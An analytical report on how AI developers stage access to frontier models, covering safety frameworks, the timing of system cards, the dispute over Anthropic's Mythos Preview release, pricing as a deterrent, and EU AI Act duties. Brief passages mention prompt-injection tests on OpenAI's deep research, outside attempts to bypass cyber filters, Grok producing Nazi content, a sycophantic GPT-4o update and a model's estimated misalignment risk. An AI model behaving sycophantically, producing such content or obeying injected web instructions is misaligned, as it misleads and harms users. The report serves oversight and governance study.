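Anthropic has some evidence that assessing models frequently can make each assessment worse. Its original policy called for capability evaluations every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic also admitted that it finished one round three days late, and said the delay had produced higher-quality results. Requiring a full determination for every new group of customers could cause the same problem, especially if the same few specialists had to write them all.

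In its advice to the whole industry, Anthropic likewise suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release. This is a good reason not to repeat tests whose results can't have changed, but a weaker reason to skip a brief check that the old analysis still describes the people who are about to get access. That check requires no new capability tests and might take an afternoon.

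Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, was stricter about expansion to general access. It opened with a commitment not to deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". For the more dangerous models, general access required safeguards that had passed intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a malicious user would. Access for internal use, safety testing or sufficiently trusted users instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring.

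Moving a model from trusted partners to the public therefore changed the standard that its safeguards had to meet. If Anthropic had relied on access controls during a preview, it had to pass the red-teaming before general release. However, the old policy did little about later growth in access, because its schedule for new assessments depended on a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements to the model, not on who was using it.

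Anthropic's current policy no longer has a separate test for the move from trusted users to everyone. The public may still be just as well protected as before, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it built under the old rules, including filters, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming and rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

The rewrite also weakened the consequences of falling short. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That concern is about whether to release a model at all, and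 it gives a company little reason to skip checking its safeguards before extending access from one group of users to the next.

### Four other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are also among the twelve companies in METR's survey. The table covers the 2025 versions of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these policies often, and xAI has already adopted a newer one.

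| Developer | Event that calls for a decision | Limited release | Later expansion of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Release outside the company | A high-risk model stays with a small research team until safeguards lower the risk | No specific rule |
| Microsoft | Deployment | Trusted users may try an advanced model before general availability | No specific rule; checks for capability gains at least every six months |
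| Amazon | Deployment of a model that has reached a critical threshold | No specific rule | No specific rule; new tests before major updates that could add capabilities |
| xAI | Deployment | Some functions may go only to trusted parties | No specific rule; controls may differ between types of user |

Microsoft's framework comes closest to describing a staged rollout. It treats a trial with trusted users as a way to learn how a model performs in practice before general availability, but it doesn't specify what the trial has to show. Microsoft's six-monthly checks and Amazon's tests before major updates both test for changes in the model's abilities, so neither would detect a safeguard that had stopped working because the audience had changed.

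xAI's 2025 policy had an unusually specific condition for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests. A number like that is easy to check, but it doesn't take account of scale. A model that received 100,000 such requests a day could give nearly 5,000 forbidden answers and still meet the condition.

The successor policy is the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports tests under this framework for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The card covers two ways of deploying the model, one of which runs a single agent. Using one assessment for both is sensible as long as xAI tests whatever differs between them.

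## Claude Mythos from its first partners to the public

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff, then to a few outside organisations, then to a larger group. An earlier version of the company's rule on public deployment was in force at the time. In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor model. The company's documents give dates for most of these steps. Critics argue that at one step, it published its risk analysis weeks late.

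### The steps and what Anthropic published

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the company's policy took effect. The model had looked very capable during training, so Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether it was likely to damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, this was the company's first such review before wide internal use of a model.

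After the internal release, Anthropic released the model to "a small set of external customers", according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document on the risk that Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own. The document gives no date for this release. These customers were presumably the launch partners of Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. They must have had the model before 7 April, because that day's announcement included testimonials from some of them.

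On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and the programme, extended access to about 40 more organisations, and published the system card and the risk update. The partners maintain important software, and Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations. Of all the expansions in the series, this one came closest to changing only the number of users, since the new organisations were similar to the earlier ones and apparently got the same model on similar terms.

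The public release came on 9 June, and it involved a new model. Anthropic offered the same weights in two forms, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers together. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was for everyone. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and was for vetted users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch of Fable 5 that day. Customers could use it through subscription plans and the API, according to *Behold Mythos!*, while Mythos 5 went first to selected Glasswing partners. (Mythos 5 soon became unavailable, and the announcements listed with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* include its return for some American organisations after government approval.)

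| Step in 2026 | What changed | Assessment published at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | New model, staff only | None; Anthropic described its 24-hour review in April |
| Launch partners, before 7 April | First outside users | None |
| About 40 more organisations, announced 7 April | More users | System card and alignment risk update |
| About 150 more organisations, 2 June | More users | Apparently no separate one |
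| Fable 5 for the public, 9 June | New model, new users, added safeguards | Joint system card |
| Mythos 5 for vetted users, 9 June | New model, fewer restrictions than Fable 5 | Joint system card |

### Why Mythos Preview stayed with partners

The April system card explains the release decision. In tests, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Both attackers and defenders could use this ability, so Anthropic gave the model to only a small number of partners. In a footnote, the company added that the decision against general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

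That is consistent with the policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without breaking the policy if the Responsible Scaling Officer approved and the company published the required risk discussion. Anthropic made the choice to limit access separately, and the policy contained no test for lifting that limit.

Anthropic didn't promise to ever release Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to learn from the model while developing later models for general access and the safeguards they would need. The partners' stage therefore prepared for the release of a different model, and what the partners learned about Mythos Preview could only partly apply to that model.

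In the same section, Anthropic also applied the policy to the model. It acknowledged that Mythos Preview was "significantly more capable" than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest Risk Report, and quoted its duty to publish a discussion of such a model. It concluded that catastrophic risk was still low, and that the risk from misalignment was very low but higher than for earlier models. It also judged that the model could not dramatically speed up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

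### One set of weights for two audiences

The June release shows a useful way to divide an assessment when different users get the same weights. Anthropic generally measured dangerous abilities on Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, and tested those safeguards on Fable 5. It didn't have to repeat tests whose results depend only on the weights, but it still checked the protections the public would get.

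Fable 5 has new filters for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities, or building frontier AI. If a filter triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user. On the main API, the request fails unless the customer has set up a fallback. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although the underlying model is far better at them. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, tried to bypass the cyber filters, and Anthropic concluded that bypassing them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

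Anthropic accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Each improvement would slightly expand access. Anthropic made the first adjustment on 11 June, two days after launch, when it changed how the filters for frontier AI development behaved and revised the system card.

Wider access also changed the analysis of misalignment. In April, Anthropic left out dangers from outside use because Mythos Preview wasn't generally available. In June, it added the dangers that the model might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Both depend on who uses the model, so comparing only test scores would not have revealed them. But if any launch partner was a large AI developer, the first danger already existed in the spring.

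The biology results show how quickly an advance judgment can go out of date when the model changes too. In April, Anthropic wrote, with substantial uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. This was close to an advance determination for one type of risk, but two months later Anthropic had a stronger model and had to reassess that risk.

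In one June test, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist, using Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggested that Mythos 5 could make up for missing expertise. Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for new weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than before. It blocked Fable 5 from helping with frontier biology research and planned to offer that help only to vetted users.

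### The charge of late publication

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to publish a discussion "when we publicly deploy" a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. The discussion had to explain how the model affected the report's analysis. Soon after the April announcement, critics argued online that Anthropic had probably broken this commitment. Their argument runs as follows:

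1. A risk discussion is due when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.
2. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report.
3. Anthropic treated the April release as a public deployment, even though only selected organisations had access.
4. No principled line separates the 40 or so organisations in that release from the launch partners, so giving the model to the launch partners was a public deployment too.
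5. The launch partners had the model weeks before Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, so the discussion was late.

The policy's wording supports the claim that a discussion was due at deployment, because it allows 30 days for models used inside the company but no such period for public ones. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than its predecessors.

Some launch partners had access before 7 April, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how long before. Anthropic wrote that its staff got the model first, and they got it on 24 February, so the partners had it for at most six weeks before 7 April. They probably had it for several weeks, because testimonials take time to prepare.

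The disagreement is mainly about what "publicly deploy" means, which Anthropic didn't define in the clause that uses the term. The critics' best evidence that it covers partner access is the April system card. There, Anthropic quoted its duty to publish a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model, then immediately discussed Mythos Preview. It also described the risk update as part of its implementation of the policy. If Anthropic thought on 7 April that the duty applied, it must have thought that a release to selected organisations could count as public.

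The critics' claim that no principled line separates the two groups is harder to defend as it stands. They suggested that the most natural boundary is between use inside Anthropic and use anywhere else. But Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. If any outside access counted as public deployment, Anthropic would have had to publish its conclusions before those testers could contribute to them.

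A narrower boundary avoids this problem by separating testers, who examine a model for safety, from partners, who use it for their own work on systems that other people depend on. A misaligned model could do serious damage there, and the critics pointed out that an attack through the launch partners could affect most of the internet. By this standard, the launch partners belong with the 40 later organisations. Anthropic could reply that the launch partners were still trying the model out, but their testimonials make it hard to describe them only as testers.

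### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's best defence is that neither group's access was public. In ordinary English, a company has publicly deployed a product when the public can use it, and only the chosen organisations could use Mythos Preview. On this reading, the clause about public deployment didn't apply in March or on 7 April, so Anthropic missed no deadline under it.

Parts of the system card support this reading. Anthropic explained that it had renamed a section previously called "Release decision process" partly because "the model has not been released". It also wrote that it considered documenting the model important despite the lack of general access, which sounds more like a voluntary choice than a duty. But elsewhere in the card, it wrote that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, so its use of the word "release" is weak evidence either way.

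One commenter who favoured the ordinary reading suggested that Anthropic had put little thought into the passage about its duty. It might have copied the passage from an earlier card, or drafted it when it still planned a public release. Copying is unlikely, because this was Anthropic's first system card under version 3.0 and the passage quotes that version's new clause. The earlier drafting is possible, but nothing in the card confirms it.

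Another commenter replied that Anthropic shouldn't benefit from ambiguity in commitments it wrote itself. This is a reasonable principle for a policy meant to reassure outsiders, who had no say in the wording and can't see how the company applies it. Many courts similarly interpret unclear contracts against the party that wrote them. The principle gives Anthropic a strong reason to write clearer commitments, but it doesn't show what the company meant by "publicly deploy" in February.

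Others noted that, on the ordinary reading, Anthropic had rules for public models and for internal ones but no specific rule for a model used by outside partners. One commenter thought such categories should be based on the risks involved. For misalignment, a few partners with sensitive systems may matter more than a million people asking for recipes.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charge in public. Its Responsible Scaling Officer may have settled the question internally.

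Anthropic probably acted against the more natural reading of its system card, but not clearly against the policy. The critics thought the details mattered little for catastrophic risk. They were more worried that a company unable to follow a simple checklist would do badly on harder decisions under more pressure. An earlier discussion might also have been less complete, since Anthropic found some problems late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. It could have published a short assessment when the launch partners got access and a fuller one in April.

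### The deadline for internal models

If partner access wasn't public, Anthropic may still have had to publish a discussion under its rule for internal models. Version 3.0 required one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model used inside the company could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models".

Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began on 24 February. The policy required publication within 30 days of the determination. If Anthropic had made the determination on 24 February, the discussion would have been due by 26 March. If it made the determination on or after 8 March, it met the deadline. The policy set no deadline for the determination itself, so a developer could use a model for months before the 30 days began.

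It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview met the test, and the critics were less confident about this part of their case. Anthropic found that the model's misalignment risk was higher than for earlier models but still very low, which may not count as significant. However, the policy automatically included any model in use for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent and that staff used it for research and model training, sometimes without frequent human involvement. This use is close to what the policy describes but doesn't clearly match it.

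Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. It changed the comparison for internal models from Anthropic's public models to the models in an earlier Risk Report, but left the clause on public deployment unchanged. The new wording could not have excused Anthropic from meeting a deadline that had passed in March.

### What changed in May

Anthropic revised the clause on individual models in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. In that version's summary, Anthropic wrote only that it had refined its "approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". It quoted part of the new test in the June system card. The table's last column uses the wording from the July version of the policy, which contains the full clause and lists no change to it.

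| | Version 3.0, February | Wording since version 3.3, May |
|---|---|---|
| Event for public models | Anthropic publicly deploys the model | The same |
| Models used for comparison | Those in the latest Risk Report | All those whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| What Anthropic must publish | How the model affects the Risk Report's analysis | An analysis of the model's relevant risks |
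| Internal models covered | Those that could pose significant extra risks of any of four kinds | Those whose risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed the risks already analysed |
| Time allowed for internal models | 30 days after Anthropic's determination | The same |
| Meaning of "publicly deploy" | Not defined in the clause | Not defined in the clause |

Anthropic gave no reason for this change in its summary, and none of its documents connects it with the dispute over Mythos Preview.

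The revision doesn't settle that dispute. Before 7 April, Anthropic had published no risk analysis of Mythos Preview, and the model was significantly more capable than those it had analysed. Under either wording, Anthropic had to publish an analysis for the launch partners if their access was a public deployment, but not otherwise. To settle the question for future releases, it would have to define "public deployment", for example as any use outside the company other than safety testing.

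The revision matters more for what happens after the first analysis. Suppose Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to everyone on 1 May, before a new Risk Report covered it. Under the older wording, the policy would have required another discussion because the model was significantly more capable than those in the latest report, although Anthropic could have argued that the April system card already provided it. By 1 June, under the revised wording, that system card would have put the model in the comparison group. The policy would have required no new analysis for a public release, even though the April analysis had left out the misalignment dangers of outside use.

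## From subscribers to free users and from API to consumer app

Most access expansions involve no vetting. A developer opens a subscription feature to free users, or adds a model already available through an API to a chat app. In these rollouts, a published safety document is usually the only visible sign that the developer made a safety decision. Evidence from four rollouts in 2025 is mixed on whether a late document means a late decision, though outsiders often assume it does.

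### Assessing late and publishing late

A developer assesses late if it gives people access before it has finished judging whether the safeguards are adequate for them, which exposes them to risks that nobody has checked. It publishes late if people get access before outsiders can read the results. Outsiders then can't find mistakes in the assessment beforehand, but the users may be just as safe.

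At any step in a rollout, a developer may finish its assessment after access begins, or finish it beforehand but publish it afterward. Because a developer can't publish results it doesn't have, a full report on launch day is good evidence that the assessment came first. If the report appears three weeks after launch, its date doesn't show whether the assessment was finished before or after access began.

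| Model or tool | First outside access | Expansions | Publication | What the company said it had tested before the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February: ChatGPT Pro subscribers | 5 February: Pro subscribers in more of Europe; 25 February: Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu; 24 April: free users, with a smaller model | System card on 25 February | Dangerous capabilities and the risks of web browsing |
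| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March: subscribers in the Gemini app | 29 March: free users | Model card on 16 April; detailed capability tests on 28 April | Development and "assurance" evaluations |
| Grok 4 | 9 July: subscribers and API customers | 10 August: free users | Model card dated 20 August | No clear statement |
| GPT-4.1 | April: API customers | May: ChatGPT | No safety report | No tests cited; OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier |

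### Deep research: tested first, published later

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that spends up to half an hour reading websites and then writes a report. OpenAI published no safety results when it launched the tool for Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. A day later, it wrote in an addendum to *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated it medium risk. It promised to publish a system card when it extended access to Plus, a cheaper plan.

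OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after Pro users got access. Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users* reports that the other paid plans got access the same day. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had finished its capability tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of selected risks. This is OpenAI's own account, but nothing contradicts it. The evidence supports a finding of late publication for the first users, but not of late assessment.

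The delay still mattered because deep research was close to the risk limit for deployment. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The company rated deep research medium in all four risk categories, and it wrote that several biology tests indicated that its models were close to the high level. Pro subscribers had been using the tool for more than three weeks before outsiders could read these assessments.

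Outsiders also had no figures to check on 2 February. A tool that reads websites may follow instructions hidden in a page. OpenAI found that one attack of this kind, which tried to make the model recommend a website, never succeeded in 197 attempts after new safety training. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. People outside the company could do this calculation only once the card was published.

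The blog post *We're in Deep Research* reports, based on an inquiry to OpenAI, that the company waited to share safety information because it thought it had to do so only when a new model reached Plus, free or API users. It regarded a Pro-only release as limited. The post argues against this view because anyone could pay the $200 for Pro, perhaps using a VPN to get around regional limits, and open several accounts. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in the post, supported gradual deployment but didn't think a $200 price excused a company from explaining its tests.

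The launch announcement included something like a conditional plan, in which OpenAI expected to add Plus users in about a month if its safety checks continued to meet its release standards. It didn't publish those standards, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would have stopped the expansion. But this is the only one of the four rollouts in which the company publicly linked the next step to further safety checks.

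### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro and called the first version experimental. Four days later, Google gave it to free users. Google said the model was popular and that it wanted to get it "into more people’s hands asap", as quoted in Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*. It didn't mention anything it had learned from subscribers in those four days.

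Google published no model card with either release. The newsletter Transformer argued that without one, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson said the company had run development evaluations and assurance evaluations before release (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, TIME later reported, the head of product for Gemini said that Google used experimental releases to collect feedback in a limited way and would publish a card at the production launch. That explanation fits the release to subscribers better than the release to free users, because by then Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of people.

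Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the first release. This version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that an AI governance expert found the card "meager". The detailed results followed on 28 April, more than a month after the first release.

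Google published late, but whether it also assessed late depends on the type of assessment. Assurance evaluations are standard tests, run by people outside the model's development team, of whether a model breaks Google's content rules, for example by producing hate speech or bad medical advice. Google states specifically that it ran these before release, and its internal safety council used them to make release decisions. But they don't measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

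For those dangers, Google seems to have relied at least partly on tests of an older model. In the May version of the card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level. Google sets an alert threshold well below each of these levels. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level.

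This method allows a release before the new model's own tests are complete, but it depends on successive models improving gradually. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model stayed below the critical level for help with cyberattacks, as Google had judged, but it crossed the alert threshold and the margin was smaller than before. In one set of hacking exercises, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

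Google didn't give dates for these tests in the card. It could have run them before 25 March and taken a month to write them up, or run some of them while free users already had the model. Google told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after release, so that part of the outside assessment came too late for the first users. It is reasonable to suspect that Google's own tests of dangerous capabilities were late too, but there is no proof.

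On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they told Google DeepMind's chief executive that calling a publicly accessible model experimental didn't release Google from its obligations. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute.

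Google has a fair defence of its publication timing. It had promised to report capabilities and risk assessments publicly, but the promise as quoted in the dispute had no deadline. Requiring every report to be ready by launch day could also make safety teams rush their tests. Still, people would naturally expect a report on a model's risks while they are deciding whether to use it. The order of testing and release is the more serious part of the complaint, because Google had committed to assessing risks before deployment.

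The parliamentarians' definition would stop a developer from using a label to postpone its duties for a product that everyone can use. It would probably have covered deep research, since anyone in a country where it was offered could buy access for $200. Their third request, for the dates of testing, would do more than the definition to show whether a company had assessed a model late. Google's model card omitted those dates, so readers have to guess when the testing took place.

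### Grok 4 and GPT-4.1

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025, and the programmer Willison (2025) noted the next day that both API customers and paying subscribers could use it. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no system card. On 10 August, xAI announced in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2025) that Grok 4 was free for all users worldwide. OpenAI had released GPT-5 to all its registered users a few days before.

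xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, which is 42 days after launch and 10 days after the free release. (TIME wrote on 29 August that no safety report existed, so xAI may have posted the card later than its date suggests, or TIME may have missed it.) Publication was late for both steps.

The evidence doesn't show when xAI assessed the model, and the company doesn't appear to have said which tests it finished before 9 July. A month later it was clearer about a related model, writing in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated specific safety-relevant behaviours before release. A similar statement in July would have given critics a definite claim to test.

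Microsoft did publish a judgment of Grok 4, after testing the model for its Azure cloud service. It found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered there. The model was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on jailbreak tests. Microsoft sold access anyway, with this warning. When a model reaches new customers through another company, the reseller can make its own safety decision, and it has less reason than the developer to describe the model favorably.

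GPT-4.1 is a different case because OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for it. Nolan reported in August that OpenAI claimed a report wasn't necessary. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI assessed GPT-4.1 late or, strictly, that it published a report late.

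The claim about capability is well supported. Google's May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports that GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on graduate-level science questions, while o3 scored 83.3%. On a test of fixing real software problems, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3 scored 69.1%. If OpenAI's safeguards were adequate for o3, a weaker model with equally good safeguards would probably add little risk of a catastrophe.

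But comparing models' capabilities is a poor way to judge the move from the API to ChatGPT, where many of the likely harms have little to do with how advanced the model is. In late April, between GPT-4.1's two releases, OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which was also well behind the company's reasoning models. In OpenAI's February figures, GPT-4o answered 3.3% of the questions on a very hard academic exam, compared with 9.1% for o1. OpenAI had good reason to check how GPT-4.1 would behave in long personal conversations before adding it to ChatGPT, even if it had no reason to repeat its weapons tests.

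### What a price keeps out

A subscription price discourages some misuse. Suppose someone expects to gain an amount V from misusing a model, a subscription costs s, and the developer's bans force the person to buy k subscriptions. The price stops the misuse only if

ks > V.

Price deters casual misusers more than serious criminals, who are the most likely to cause severe harm. A man who wants to find a former partner's address might not pay $200 for a tool that could help him, but a fraud gang that expects to make $50,000 would happily pay $2,000 for ten subscriptions.

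The formula also shows why price and monitoring work better together. If the developer catches abusers quickly, k rises and each ban costs the abuser money. When the product becomes free, s falls to zero and a banned abuser loses only the time needed to open another account.

Payment records can help a developer recognise a banned user who returns, but they are weak proof of identity. A card number may link two accounts that use different email addresses, and investigators can sometimes trace it to a person. But the card may be stolen or belong to someone else in the household. Unlike a vetting scheme, a payment gives the developer no information about what the customer plans to do.

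Price also affects the age of the users. Many children have no payment card, so a subscription often requires a parent's help, while a free app may require only an account. The developer should expect more young users after a free release. Google's May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a child-safety test, but Google ran that test on an updated model. It had opened the earlier version to free users five weeks before.

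Developers often reduce what each free user can do. In April 2025, OpenAI gave free users 5 deep research queries a month, compared with 250 for Pro subscribers, and ran the free version on a cheaper model. xAI also capped free use of Grok 4. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI opens Grok 4 access to free tier* (2025), the default mode sent only some questions to Grok 4, and xAI said these would be the complex ones.

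These limits reduce the harm one account can do, but total use can still grow. If 100,000 subscribers each make 250 queries a month and 20 million free users each make 5, the free users add 100 million queries to the subscribers' 25 million. The limits are also easy to get around with multiple free accounts. Twenty would have provided 100 deep research queries a month, as many as a $200 subscription did at launch, although from the cheaper model.

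Developers still stage rollouts by price. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can act across a customer's connected apps and run tasks on a schedule. Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers were among the first to get it, Plus and Business customers came later, and the free plan wasn't included. Computing costs are enough to explain an order like this, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considered the first customers safer.

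### Moving between an app and an API

In a consumer app, the developer controls almost everything around the model. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and can add filters, age settings and warnings. API customers usually write their own instructions, so a developer that moves from an app to an API has to rebuild any protection that depended on the app.

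xAI did this for Grok 4 Fast. On the API, it put a fixed reminder of its safety policy before every conversation and used filters to catch abusive requests. Customers can still add instructions of their own, so a test of the reminder alone wouldn't show whether it works when a customer's instructions pull the other way.

Many API customers are businesses that test a model for a particular purpose and add their own filters before their users see it. A model that moves from an API to the developer's own app loses these checks, so safety depends more on the developer's system prompt, which can also cause harm. In July 2025, after Grok had produced racist and Nazi content, the Grok account posted a post-mortem attributing this to its instructions, including one saying it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison quoted a reader who doubted this explanation because a small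 change of prompt couldn't push other models that far. Either way, xAI needed to test the model together with the instructions that the public version would use.

A safety finding can also depend on limits that apply only in the app. OpenAI rated deep research medium for persuasion and said it was poorly suited to mass campaigns because it was slow, expensive and subject to low usage limits. At launch, a campaign that needed 10,000 reports a month would have required 100 Pro subscriptions, costing $20,000. On an API without such limits, that part of the argument would no longer apply. OpenAI initially kept the model out of its API, but told TechCrunch that this decision was separate from its persuasion research and corrected a document that had suggested otherwise.

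A developer can make these differences visible in a model's system card. NeuronFeed, a news site, reported that OpenAI added a section on API safeguards to the GPT-5.5 system card on 24 April 2026. OpenAI could keep its findings about the model's abilities and add only what was different about the API.

The Grok 4.5 model card from SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, lists the products that already offered the model, including the API, coding tools and Microsoft Office add-ins. The company planned to add its consumer apps and the social network X "at a later date". A list like this lets outsiders recognise the later expansion and look for a revised card.

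## New regions, legal triggers and government approval

A developer that adds a country to a rollout may take on new legal duties there, even if the model and product don't change. Duties under European Union and California law, like those in the companies' own frameworks, apply to only some steps of a release. In June 2026, the US government intervened directly in two releases, although it had published no standard for deciding when access could widen.

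### The first supply in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce that risk. The key event is "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a model available on the EU market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

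If a developer releases a model in the United States in March and in Germany in July, the German launch is a new legal event. Launching in France in August doesn't create another one, because France is part of the same market as Germany. Opening the product to free users in Europe doesn't either, because free and paid supply count equally.

A limited preview can also count as placing a model on the market, because the definition does not require public access. A developer that sells early access to one bank in Milan has probably placed the model on the market already, and the later release to everyone in Europe would then be a further supply of the same model. Giving safety testers access is different, because the Act does not apply to testing and development before a model reaches the market.

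Providers' duty to assess systemic risk continues after they first supply a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the EU's rules, quotes European Commission guidelines that require continuous assessment throughout a model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Opening a model to the public after a trial with ten partners could reasonably count as a key decision.

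### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, most relevant providers have signed it. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that an assessment should consider how people will foreseeably use the model, including with what software and computing power.

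Before placing a model on the market, a signatory gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the risk assessment, according to the law firm BCLP. Signatories then run lighter evaluations at trigger points during the model's life, according to Kennedys, another law firm. The Code says trigger points can be based on user access, time or training compute, among other things, but developers choose their own. One company might test again each time its number of users doubled, and another only when it offered a new kind of access.

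The duty to update the model report is stricter. A signatory must update it on learning that its reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. In METR's version, the developer repeats the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, its "affordances" or the assumptions behind its acceptance of the risk change materially. Affordances are the circumstances that affect what a model can do in use, such as its tools and how much oversight it has. METR's list includes the number of users, so growth in users alone could require a new assessment. OpenAI's examples of changed deployment conditions don't mention user growth.

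The developer still has to judge whether the growth is material, which depends on what it told the AI Office. BCLP notes that the Code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. If a developer's report relies on staged access, it would be hard to argue that opening the model to everyone is immaterial, for the same reason that doing so undermines a trust-based case under OpenAI's framework.

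When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, the Code requires it to finish the update before the changed model reaches the market. This deadline may not apply when only the audience changes. A developer could argue that it hasn't changed the model and can update the report within a reasonable time after expanding access. If that argument is right, new users might have access before the reassessment is complete.

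Signatories also reassess their most capable models at least every six months. METR's draft exempts a model whose capabilities, behaviour and affordances haven't changed since the last report. A company whose user base had grown tenfold would struggle to claim that exemption if the number of users counts as an affordance. But the reassessment might come months after the growth. The full report goes to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

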